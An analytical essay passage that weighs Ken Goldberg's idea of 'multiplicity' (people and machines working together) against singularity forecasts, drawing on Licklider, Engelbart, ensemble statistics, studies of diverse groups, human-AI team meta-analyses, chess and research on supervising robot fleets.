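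Saying that people and machines "work together" in these systems is also a stretch. Someone who skips a search result may only want to find a plumber, not to improve the search engine. Klotz, in *How AI Can Amplify Human Competencies*, describes multiplicity as a partnership towards human goals, but the essay's definition doesn't specify whose goals count, and a search company mostly pursues its own. Goldberg also includes Tesla, which learns from how tens of thousands of people drive. Those people will have helped to make drivers unnecessary if Tesla succeeds in building a self-driving car.

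### Licklider, Engelbart and what Goldberg adds

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider would not have called Tesla's arrangement a partnership. He wanted people and computers to depend on each other, like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) contrasts this with automated systems in which the remaining people "are there more to help than to be helped", mostly doing jobs that engineers had failed to automate.

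In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his own work and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments, he spent several hours converting their results to a common measure, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, he would have worked between six and seven times as fast. But he was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate.

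He proposed that computers should take over this preparation by finding information, plotting graphs and testing models against data. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, because programmers could not foresee them all and the chance of at least one occurring could be large.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for the computer mouse, set out to make people better at solving complex problems by improving their tools, language, methods and training together. He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk", which calculates that one window will reflect strong sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He adopted the term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to W. Ross Ashby, but stressed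 that the amplified intelligence belongs to the person and tools as a whole, while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

Licklider and Engelbart mostly described one person working with one computer, whereas Goldberg describes many people working with many computers. But Licklider also predicted a network of "thinking centers" with many users, and the architect in Engelbart's example could give his design to a builder or client, who would add notes. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* describes team cooperation as one of the ideas Engelbart developed for his 1962 report. Licklider, however, wanted people to share computers because a large one was too fast and expensive for a single user. His plan didn't depend on the users having different views.

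Goldberg thinks differences among the people and among the algorithms make a group better than its members. He bases this on ensemble methods and experiments with human groups, though he told Deutsche Telekom that nobody yet has a good theory of why groups do better. His multiplicity also includes people who contribute unintentionally, such as someone looking for a plumber.

### Description, forecast or value?

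Goldberg uses "multiplicity" to describe present systems, predict future ones and express what he wants. The description is largely accurate, since search engines and spam filters combine many algorithms with input from many people. However, it applies to almost any system that learns from human examples. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people would fit the description, even if it later replaced some of those people.

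The description is also compatible with a later singularity. Licklider recognised that the same was true of his own proposal for a symbiosis between people and computers. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what only people could then do, and he conceded that they would dominate in the distant future. He proposed symbiosis for the period before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. Licklider said the fifteen might be ten or 500, but he expected those years to be intellectually the most creative in history.

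Multiplicity could help bring about the singularity. One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was computer networks together with their users. Engelbart planned to begin with tools for programmers and use each gain in effectiveness to achieve the next, with his own research team as the first test group. He called this "bootstrapping", and it is much the same feedback that Good described, except that people remain involved. Anthropic's researchers already work in much this way, mostly using Claude as an assistant while they build its successors.

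According to Robohub, Peter Diamandis, who co-founded an organization devoted to the singularity, told Goldberg after the Davos debate that he agreed with multiplicity in principle. He could agree without giving up any of his beliefs about the future.

The two ideas conflict only if Goldberg is predicting that people will remain indispensable, which he sometimes does. In his early essay, he expected human input to "play a vital ongoing role", and in *Why we don't need to fear intelligent robots* he presents multiplicity as the future. But he told Rotman Management that people would keep their lead in general intelligence and dexterity for at least 20 years and perhaps 50 to 100. The lower end of that range falls around 2040, before Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

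In the same interview, he said he didn't expect to see a self-driving taxi "in our lifetime". Waymo had proved him wrong by 2025. He has since become more cautious. In AIhub's *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (2026), he accepted that someone might make a breakthrough in robotics after which "everything starts working", but said the field can't bet on it and needs a backup plan.

Multiplicity also expresses a preference, which no breakthrough could refute. In 2015 Nautilus asked Goldberg for an example of creativity, and he chose a performance piece by an art student, saying a robot could not have come up with it. He added that he didn't want robots to do such things, because he wanted people to keep that for themselves. Someone who shares this preference has a reason to keep people in the arts even if machines become better artists. The preference gives much less reason to keep people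 filtering spam, where most of us only want the filter to work.

Goldberg's essay also treats the singularity as a symptom of polarisation, because the idea involves an intelligence separate from people and superior to them. This diagnosis is weak, because Good published the idea in the 1960s. It also has no bearing on whether the prediction is true.

### A different question, for researchers and for schools

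Goldberg wants people to stop asking when machines will surpass human intelligence and ask instead, "How can humans work together with machines in new ways?" This is good advice for someone choosing next year's research project, because better ways to combine people and machines would be useful whether superintelligence is five years away or fifty. It is less helpful for decisions that have to hold up for decades, such as Goldberg's own plan for education.

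In 1910 only 10 per cent of American students attended high school. As machines took over farm work, reformers built thousands of schools to prepare children for other jobs, and by 1950 the figure was 80 per cent. Goldberg calls for a similar "Multiplicity Movement" in schools, which he thinks still teach too much conformity and obedience. Students would concentrate on what he considers uniquely human skills: creativity, curiosity, imagination, empathy, communication, diversity and innovation. AI would help by setting exercises that adapt to each student and reveal individual strengths.

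Diversity is an odd item on this list, since it is a property of a group and not a skill a student can practise. A more serious difficulty is that a child who starts school now may still be working in sixty years. Anyone designing a curriculum around what machines can't do must therefore forecast what they will be able to do, which brings back the question Goldberg wanted to set aside. The reformers of 1910 had an easier task, because tractors would not become able to do jobs such as bookkeeping.

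### How the essay's claims have aged

Goldberg appeals to expert opinion without citing a survey, and his claims about it became stronger over time. Boing Boing's *Robots and humans, working together in harmony?* quotes his 2017 article, which said that "most computer scientists" considered predictions about robots stealing jobs greatly exaggerated. In the later essay, he attributes this view to "almost all computer scientists" and extends it to predictions that machines will surpass general intelligence.

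The claim about general intelligence was doubtful even then, since the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task within decades. The survey doesn't directly refute Goldberg, because someone who gives a date decades away could still consider a prediction of 2027 greatly exaggerated. But in the Cybernews poll, almost two-thirds of the researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Even allowing for that poll's weaknesses, Goldberg's "almost all" is no longer believable.

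The claim about jobs has held up better. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected the automation of every occupation to come much later, and the Hangzhou vote also supported the claim, though it is little evidence about office work. But Goldberg told Nautilus in 2026 that AI had made it harder for computer science graduates to find jobs than five years earlier, though he expects them to adapt.

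His view of creativity has changed more. In 2015 he told Robohub that there was no sign of computers getting better at "creativity, design, or any form of innovation". He told Nautilus that generating ideas is easy but recognising good ones is hard. A simple program could combine 10,000 film titles into 100 million pairs, a few of which would make good films, but somebody would have to find them. A program trained on past successes could help with the search, but he thought it would only find ideas similar to those successes.

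This argument has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. If recognising good ideas is the hard part, machines should become inventive first in fields where a computer can recognise them. That is roughly what happened in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a formal proof or time a piece of code. No comparable check exists for films, so Goldberg's doubts still have some force there.

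A little over a year after ChatGPT's release, CITRIS, a University of California research institute to which Goldberg belongs, reported that he thought he had been partly wrong about machine creativity. He now believed that systems like ChatGPT had an artificial creativity that came from large numbers of examples, but that people still had an advantage because they also draw on lived experience and emotions. By 2026 his students were using language models to write programs for robots, and he called this kind of work the biggest thing since the internet. This is hard to reconcile with a curriculum that treats innovation as something AI can't replicate.

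Empathy is harder to test because Goldberg partly defines it as something machines can't have. He told Rotman Management that feeling empathy requires putting yourself in a human being's position, which machines will never be able to do. Even if he is right, a patient might find a machine comforting. In the AIhub interview he again said that no robot would ever understand a person's stress, and he pointed to shortages of teachers, nurses and carers. Yet he also said that if he needs help getting dressed when he is old, he would rather have a robot than a stranger. People evidently want human contact in only some jobs. Schools could prepare students for those jobs, and better machines would not necessarily make that training obsolete.

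## Do groups of people and machines do better than the best machine alone?

Goldberg's claim that diverse groups outperform their members needs evidence, unlike a preference for human teachers and nurses. He relies on ensembles and human groups, but mixed teams of people and machines are a separate case. Researchers have now run several hundred experiments on these mixed teams.

### Why a hundred similar judges are hardly better than one

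Suppose that several judges each estimate the price of a house and we take the average. Each judge's errors average out to zero over many houses, and their variance, *s*², measures how widely they spread. The correlation between two judges' errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always make the same mistake. A textbook chapter called *Random Forests* gives the variance of the average of *n* such judges:

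*rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*

If *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.3, the average of a hundred judges has a variance of 0.307, less than a third of a single judge's. If *r* = 0.9, the variance is 0.901, so the other 99 judges reduce it by only about a tenth. Extra judges shrink only the second term of the formula. The average of two judges with a correlation of 0.3 therefore has a lower variance (0.65) than the average of a million judges with a correlation of 0.9 (about 0.9). This supports Salvaggio's complaint about large groups of identical agents.

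Averaging also does nothing about errors that the judges make on every house. If all of them overestimate by £10,000, so does the average.

A decision tree is a program that reaches an answer through a series of questions about the data, and a random forest is a group of many trees that vote on the answer. To make the trees differ, the programmer trains each one on a different random sample of the examples and limits the choice of each question to a small random set of variables. Goldberg writes that Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler proved that, in complex problems with noisy data, a group of trees "will always outperform a single tree" if the trees are diverse enough.

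Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, proved something different, an upper limit on the error rate of a very large forest:

*r*(1 − *q*²)/*q*²

Here *r* is the average correlation between trees, and *q*, their strength, is the average amount by which the right answer's share of the votes exceeds that of the most popular wrong answer. In a yes-or-no problem where the average tree is right 80 per cent of the time, *q* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If *r* is 0.1, the forest is wrong at most 18 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the average tree. If *r* is 0.3, the limit rises to 53 per cent, which is too high to guarantee that the forest does better than the average tree.

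Breiman thought the limit was probably loose, and his experiments support this. In an artificial problem with ten categories and a thousand weak clues, the formula's limit on the forest's error rate was 76 per cent, but the forest was wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Its average tree was wrong 60 per cent of the time. On 19 other data sets, the forest always made fewer errors than its average tree.

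Goldberg's "always" is a good rule of thumb, but it is stronger than what the proof establishes. Diversity doesn't help if the trees are too weak. If three independent judges are each right 40 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote will be right only 35 per cent of the time.

For forests that predict numbers, Breiman proved that if the trees have no overall bias, the forest's average squared error is at most *r* times that of its average tree. But the average tree is a weak standard of comparison, because choosing variables at random makes it less accurate. Three independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time are right about 65 per cent of the time when they vote, which is still worse than a single judge who is right 90 per cent. The same applies to a mixed team if one machine is far better than everyone else.

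### Can diversity beat ability?

People who solve a problem together don't have to average their answers, because one can continue where another gets stuck. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that combining different problem-solving tools therefore brings gains that a range of opinions alone would not. He and Lu Hong had presented a simulation and a theorem to support this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, they meant diversity in how people think about and approach a problem, which need not differ by race, gender or age.

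Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Simulated solvers search for a high point on a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100. Each solver has three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the numbers 4, 12 and 5 looks 4 points ahead, then 12, then 5, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher point. In a group, the next solver continues from where the last one stopped, and the group stops when nobody can find a higher point.

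Nine solvers picked at random reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine that did best individually. The random group did better in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. The best solvers did worse as a group because they were too similar. On one landscape, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their numbers, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the idea behind the theorem with a small example. A problem has four possible solutions, from *a* (the worst) to *d* (the best). One solver can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but can't improve *b*. Another is worse on average and can only improve *b* to *c*. Starting from *a*, the first solver gets stuck at *b*, and so would any number of identical copies. The two different solvers together can go from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*.

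The theorem assumes that no solver is perfect, that for every solution except the best one at least one solver can improve it, and that no solver makes a solution worse. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the best individuals, if there are enough candidates to choose from.

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Thompson's example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. If you roll the die 50 times, the group you get almost certainly includes all six solvers, who together always find the best solution. If you roll it 10,000 times and pick the best 50, you almost certainly get 50 copies of the best solver, who together do no better than one. The first group wins, but an employer choosing among real applicants could not hire the same person 50 times.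 Thompson also found that the theorem fails if two solutions can have equal value, though an extra assumption easily fixes this.

Thompson also reran the simulation. Groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median random group, so she attributed the original result to randomness instead of diversity. Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that her criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but he valued her discussion of randomness.

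Grim and colleagues also disagreed with her about randomness. The original score compared solvers' numbers position by position, so it counted 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different. When Grim's team chose groups that covered as many different numbers as possible, those groups beat the random ones.

I think Thompson is right about the theorem and Grim about the simulation, but the simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. When heights are random, a solver that does well on one landscape is no more likely to do well on the next, so the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. When Grim's team gave neighbouring points similar heights, solvers that did well on one landscape tended to do well on others, and groups of the best solvers did slightly better than diverse groups. Diverse groups did better again when the solvers' numbers could go up to 24 instead of 12. *Modeling cognitive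 diversity in group problem solving* concludes that such models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

The models also assume that every solver can see at once whether a suggestion is an improvement, so bad advice does no harm. Real teams often have to decide whose advice to take without knowing who is right.

### Is diversity more important than total IQ?

Goldberg claims that experiments show the diversity of a group's members is "more important than their total IQ". He doesn't name any experiments in the essay, but his 2019 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* cites a 2010 *Science* study by Anita Woolley and colleagues. They gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five, and found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The members' average intelligence predicted this general ability only weakly. That ability was more closely related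 to how well members could read other people's feelings, how evenly they shared the talking, and how many of them were women.

These results are mainly about cooperation. A group of people who think alike but listen to one another might do very well, so the study doesn't show that diversity of thought matters more than IQ.

Researchers have since disagreed about how much individual IQ matters. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants and found again that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill.

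The answer also varies with the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more when they solved hard technical or mathematical problems. Goldberg's claim is therefore too general, though the evidence supports the weaker claim that the cleverest individuals don't always make the best group.

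### What happens when people and machines work together?

People working with a machine might do better than they would alone but still do worse than the machine would alone. The case for multiplicity depends on mixed teams doing better than their best member working alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could compare experiments with different scoring systems. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

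When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. The table shows how often the answers were right.

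| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The people judging hotel reviews probably knew some things that the AI didn't. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88 per cent of the time. But the participants couldn't tell which one was right, and they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

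This standard is a little unfair to mixed teams, because an organisation has to choose between a person and a machine before it knows which will do better. In most of the experiments, people made the decisions with advice from an AI system, so the results are only indirect evidence about the large, varied groups Goldberg has in mind.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain could have been due to chance, because only 34 of the results came from creative tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that creative work suits mixed teams because people can supply the idea and leave the routine details to the machine. They hoped that generative AI would do better.

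So far they haven't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected experiments on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their first analysis. In the results of 26 October 2026, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. That loss looks larger than in the first analysis, but the margins of error overlap. The 0.35 estimate is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

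Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging for Goldberg because only three experiments in the first analysis assigned the parts in advance, and there may be much better ways to divide the work than anyone has tried. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

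*AutoAnalysis* is itself the work of people and machines. OpenAI's models found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers then checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did one of Anthropic's models. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers, and it found no incorrect figures in the results it checked. These checks are small, and agreement between two companies' models is less reassuring if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

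### How the human contribution to chess shrank

Chess players have had longer than most people to learn to work with machines. Vinge proposed tournaments for teams of people and computers in 1993. In 1998, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov the year before.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it against a field that included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were very good at directing their chess programs and deciding which advice to follow. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a machine could matter more than a strong player or a powerful computer.

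Teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines alone because the engines of the time still made mistakes that people could recognise. Engines have since gained hundreds of Elo points, while the best human players have hardly improved. Someone who overrules a top engine today is nearly always wrong. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines, most games between the leading players end in draws. People can still choose the opening or decide which positions the engine should examine longest, but they gain little by it.

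Chess is an extreme case because its rules never change, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a program can practise against itself any number of times. Few jobs are like that, though programming and mathematics come closer than most.

### When does a person add something?

A person can improve on a machine's decisions only if the person is right in some cases where the machine is wrong and the team has a way to recognise those cases. Hong and Page's simulated solvers can always tell which solution is better, because they can see the height of each point. The people judging hotel reviews had no way to tell when they were right and the machine was wrong.

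Both conditions get harder to meet as machines improve. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 81 per cent of the time, and the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, the person is right in 61 per cent of their disagreements. If the machine improves to 99 per cent, the person is right in only 4 per cent. The two still disagree on about a fifth of the questions, so always siding with the person would introduce about 23 mistakes for each one corrected.

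A person who helps to estimate a quantity faces the same problem. The next table shows the most that averaging in a person's estimates can reduce the variance of a machine's errors, if neither is biased overall and the weights are the best possible.

| Machine's typical error, relative to the person's | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | Related errors (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 35% |
| Half | 20% | 4% |
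| A quarter | 6% | none |
| A tenth | 1% | none |

Including a person's estimate improves the average only if the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's is smaller than the ratio in the first column. When the errors are uncorrelated, even a poor human estimate adds some information, but as the machine improves, it eventually adds too little to justify paying for the person's time. When the errors are correlated, the best weight for the person's estimate falls to zero once the machine is good enough. A language model learns from human writing and probably picks up some human mistakes, so the last column seems more realistic for it.

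Another machine may also make different errors from the first and cost less than a person. Research on random forests is a good argument for using diverse judges, but the judges in that research are decision trees, not people.

### Goals and responsibility

Goldberg's defenders can reply that a team may make more mistakes than a machine and still do less harm. Suppose that a machine makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 cases. A human checker catches half of these mistakes but also wrongly overrules two correct decisions per 1,000 cases. The team now makes 2.5 mistakes per 1,000 cases instead of one. Yet if a dangerous mistake does a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention, the total harm falls from 100 units to 52. The team would still score worse than the machine in a study that counted only right answers. Licklider gave people a similar role when he left the very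 unlikely situations to them.

People also have goals that a machine can't decide for them. A patient who chooses between a longer life and a more active one is deciding which matters more, not making an estimate that a machine might improve. The machine may predict the effects of each treatment more accurately than any doctor, and might even predict the patient's decision, but the choice still belongs to the patient. I find this the most durable defence because it doesn't depend on machines having any particular weakness.

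The argument that people should set the goals supports only part of multiplicity. Goldberg wants people and machines to solve problems together, but a patient could choose the goal and leave everything else to machines. Someone who expects superintelligence could also agree that people should set its goals, and many who worry about superintelligence want that.

Responsibility is another reason to keep people involved. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing mixed teams with people alone can be appropriate where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A hospital may want a doctor to approve each treatment so that somebody is responsible for it. But a doctor who, like the people judging hotel reviews, can't tell when the machine is wrong only gives the hospital someone to blame. To protect patients, the doctor needs enough time and independent information to find the machine's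 mistakes, and will need more of both as those mistakes become rarer.

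## What would researchers do differently under multiplicity?

A field that adopted multiplicity would do more research on how people with limited time choose which of a machine's decisions to check. Doctors face this problem, and Goldberg's laboratory has studied it for people who supervise robots. The table compares the priorities of such a field with those of one organised around the singularity.

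| | Singularity narrative | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | When will machines surpass people and start improving themselves? | How can people and machines work together in new ways? |
| What researchers build | Automated AI researchers and robots that work alone | Robots and software that share work with people |
| What they measure | Autonomy: how much a system can do without help | How much human effort a system saves |
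| What they fear | Losing control of the machines | Excluding people from work and decisions |

In practice these priorities overlap. A robot that needs help half as often is more autonomous and also saves its supervisor half the effort, so a laboratory could present the same experiment as progress towards either goal. The priorities differ when a machine could do without people altogether. Under the singularity narrative that is success, but a supporter of multiplicity would still have to ask whether people should stay involved.

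### Cloud robotics and co-robots

Goldberg's main example from his own field is cloud robotics, in which robots use remote computers over a network instead of relying only on the ones they carry. In his essay on multiplicity, Goldberg lists four benefits:

- Robots can draw on large shared libraries of images, maps, object data and code.
- They can send heavy calculations, such as planning a movement, to many computers working in parallel.
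- They can learn collectively by sharing the movements they tried, their control programs and the results.
- They can get help from people, who label images for them or get them out of trouble.

Only the last of these requires people while the robots are working. A thousand warehouse robots, for example, could share maps and experience with nobody on duty. Goldberg also mentions problems with network delay, reliability, security and privacy. Delay matters because a glass that falls from a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a robot that waits half a second for instructions can't catch it.

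The US government's National Robotics Initiative put more emphasis on people by funding research on "co-robots", which work beside people or directly support them. The National Science Foundation, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture started it jointly in 2011. Its second phase aimed to make such robots common in everyday life. Goldberg cites that phase in his 2019 comment, where he names co-robotics, human–robot interaction, deep learning and cloud robotics as four fields that are speeding up the trend towards robots that work safely with people.

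### When should a robot call for help?

Amazon, Waymo and several other companies employ people who supervise fleets of robots remotely and take over when one gets stuck. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Goldberg's laboratory, studies how to divide a few people among many robots. The robots work independently, but they all run the same control policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. When a person steers one robot, the system records those actions as training data, so the whole fleet learns from the correction.

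The method gives each robot a priority score at every time step and then assigns people by these rules:

1. Anyone who is freeing a stuck robot finishes the job, and anyone who is steering a robot stays with it for a minimum time.
2. After that, the person stays only if the robot still has a high priority.
3. Each free person goes to the highest-priority robot that has no helper.
4. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free.

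The researchers' preferred version gives priority to stuck robots, then to robots that are uncertain what to do, then to robots that are likely to get stuck. At first, however, it leaves stuck robots idle, because the policy is still so poor that people are more useful demonstrating the task. When a robot's movements can vary continuously, the system measures uncertainty by training several neural networks on different samples of the data and checking how much their outputs differ.

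In this ensemble, disagreement among the members is a signal to call a person, and the members don't vote on an answer. The people who judged hotel reviews had no such signal.

Hoque and colleagues also proposed a measure called return on human effort. For *N* robots and *M* people, it is the expected value of

(*M*/*N*) × *S*/(1 + *H*)

Here *S* is the fleet's total reward, which in the experiments was the number of tasks it completed. *H* is the total time people spent helping, measured in hundreds of time steps. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

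Suppose that 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 5,000 tasks and need 20,000 time steps of help. *H* is then 200, and the return is 0.1 × 5,000/201, or about 2.5. If another way of assigning people completes only 4,000 tasks but needs half as much help, the return rises to about 4. A fleet that completes 1,000 tasks with no help has a return of 100. The return measures how efficiently a company uses its supervisors, but it gives the company no reason to keep them once the robots can work without help.

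In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the preferred version of the new method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. It completed the most tasks whether the robots had to walk on two legs, walk on four legs, or turn a cube in a four-fingered hand. Its advantage in return was smaller for the cube, which the robots also dropped more often, perhaps because each reset gave them another chance to drop it. The supervisors were programs that had already learned the tasks, so the results show little about how real people would perform.

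Hoque and colleagues then had two people supervise four real robot arms, each pushing a small cube to a target. The new method again performed best, but only by a small margin. One possible reason is that pushing the cube in either of two directions often works equally well. The robots had only four pushes to choose from, so the system used a single network and measured how evenly it spread its probability among them. A network that has learned from examples of both good pushes splits its probability between them, and the robot then asks for help it doesn't need.

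The method also assumed that all supervisors act alike, which is the opposite of the diversity Goldberg values. Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, allowed for supervisors who perform the same task in different ways. In a physical block-pushing test, their method achieved 4.5 times the return on human effort of earlier methods, but it needed more computing. They treated differences between people as a difficulty for the robots, not as a source of better answers. Other researchers seem to have the robot learn when to ask for help, an approach that *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested on exploration tasks.

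### From correcting robots to grading them

By 2026 researchers were trying to make each supervisor more productive. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which two people supervise twelve robots. One, a trained teleoperator, takes over by remote control and demonstrates how to recover from mistakes. The other walks among the robots, notices which failures recur, calls for takeovers and puts the objects back. Software then keeps the parts of the recordings where a robot made progress or recovered, and discards idle time and the moves that led to failure. The robots succeeded 80 to 95 per cent of the time on four tasks and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before.

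In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on the successes and failures of 16 two-armed robots and on occasional human corrections. The model averaged 95 per cent success on eight tasks, including brewing tea and making cocktails.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes robots that people first taught by demonstrating each task and correcting the robots' mistakes. After that, the robots learned only from the fleet's own actions, without human corrections. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trains the shared policy more often on what the robots did around those moments.

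Extra training raised the robots' average success from 81 to 97 per cent across five tasks, including folding clothes and packaging phones. Six people who did the same tasks by remote control also averaged about 81 per cent, though they would presumably have done better with their own hands. With 96 robots, the training raised success at packaging phones from 79 to 98 per cent, but with only eight, it made the policy worse. This supports Goldberg's claim that robots benefit from learning collectively.

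The same experiments suggest why engineers want to remove the human teacher. When people supplied corrections, adding robots helped at first, but then the gains levelled off on two tasks and performance fell on a third, possibly because people couldn't keep watch over so many robots.

The 96 robots still depended on people. Operators watched for danger, put the objects back and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The whole fleet stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. But these are the kind of jobs left over from automation that Licklider complained about.

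### One shared brain or many specialists?

All 96 robots learned from one shared policy. Amanda Prorok, a professor of collective intelligence and robotics at Cambridge, argues for a different kind of collective in a September 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*. According to Gardner (2025), Prorok wants groups of diverse, specialised robots that depend on one another and learn to cooperate from the start, and she objects to building all-purpose robots that run on the same general "brain".

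Prorok argues that making a single large model more capable takes disproportionate amounts of data, energy and time. She adds that such models are often too big to run on the robot itself and too slow for rapid control. Specialists that learn together could also discover their own limits, and so learn when to call on another robot.

The fleet experiment counts against part of this argument. Its robots packaged phones reliably even though a large model on remote computers sent them their movements, and most of the messages took 200 to 250 milliseconds. Prorok is right that such delays would be too long for tasks that need very fast corrections. Her cost argument is incomplete, because a group of specialists saves money only if training them all and teaching them to cooperate costs less than training the large model. The idea that robots should learn their own limits is more promising, and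 it would also help them decide when to call a person. But her proposal works just as well for a group with no people in it.

### Good old-fashioned engineering

To get useful robots sooner despite the data gap, Goldberg proposes combining learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. By this he means modularity, metrics and step-by-step algorithms based on geometry and physics. One module might calculate which joint angles will put the gripper in the right place, while another combines several noisy measurements to estimate where an object is. Engineers can test, repair or replace each module separately, which is much harder with one network that turns camera images directly into movements.

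In the talk *Is Data all you need?*, Goldberg (2024) compared this approach to biological brains, which evolved to be modular. His group had combined engineering and learning to untangle cables, stitch wounds and put things in bags. Ambi Robotics' package-sorting machines use the same combination. They work on their own but drop a package a few times an hour, and then a person helps. Ambi has used the data from sorting to teach its machines the quite different job of stacking packages. Goldberg wants other companies, like Ambi, to start with one useful job and move on to related ones as they collect data.

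At ICRA in 2026, he presented his laboratory's Dex-Net project, begun nearly ten years earlier, as a model for combining the two approaches. According to Leiphone, the team first used a probabilistic model to estimate how likely a grasp was to succeed, then built a large set of simulated examples, and finally trained a neural network on them to choose grasps for real robots.

Estimating probabilities helps compensate for inaccuracies in simulation. Nobody knows the exact friction between a gripper and an unfamiliar object, but engineers can simulate each possible grasp a hundred times with slightly different friction and positions. If one grasp holds 95 times and another only 40, the first is the safer choice even though none of the simulations is exactly right.

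Dex-Net shows that engineering can supply training data that would take far longer to collect from real robots. However, its developers did their work before the robot picked anything up, as is true of most machines. Goldberg defends this approach on grounds of reliability and speed of development, and someone who expects a singularity could accept his whole argument.

### Language models that write robot programs

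Goldberg most recently proposed that language models should write programs for robots instead of controlling them directly. In the version he presented at ICRA, the model produces a graph of connected calculations that people can interpret and verify, and several AI agents build and improve it together.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which Goldberg co-wrote, tested how well twelve language models could write such programs for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one robot arm to another. In the easiest condition, the models could use ready-made, human-designed commands and were given the exact position of every object. In the hardest, they had to combine basic functions, such as finding an object in an image or calculating joint angles, without any examples. The models succeeded less often as the researchers took away the ready-made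 commands, so the people who designed the commands for earlier robot-programming systems deserve some of the credit for those systems' success.

Seven of the paper's authors also wrote programs using the same basic functions. After debugging, their programs worked 88.5 per cent of the time on average. No language model matched this on its first attempt. The models did better when they were given the results of running their code and could try again. They did worse when given camera images directly, but better when another model described in words what had changed in the scene.

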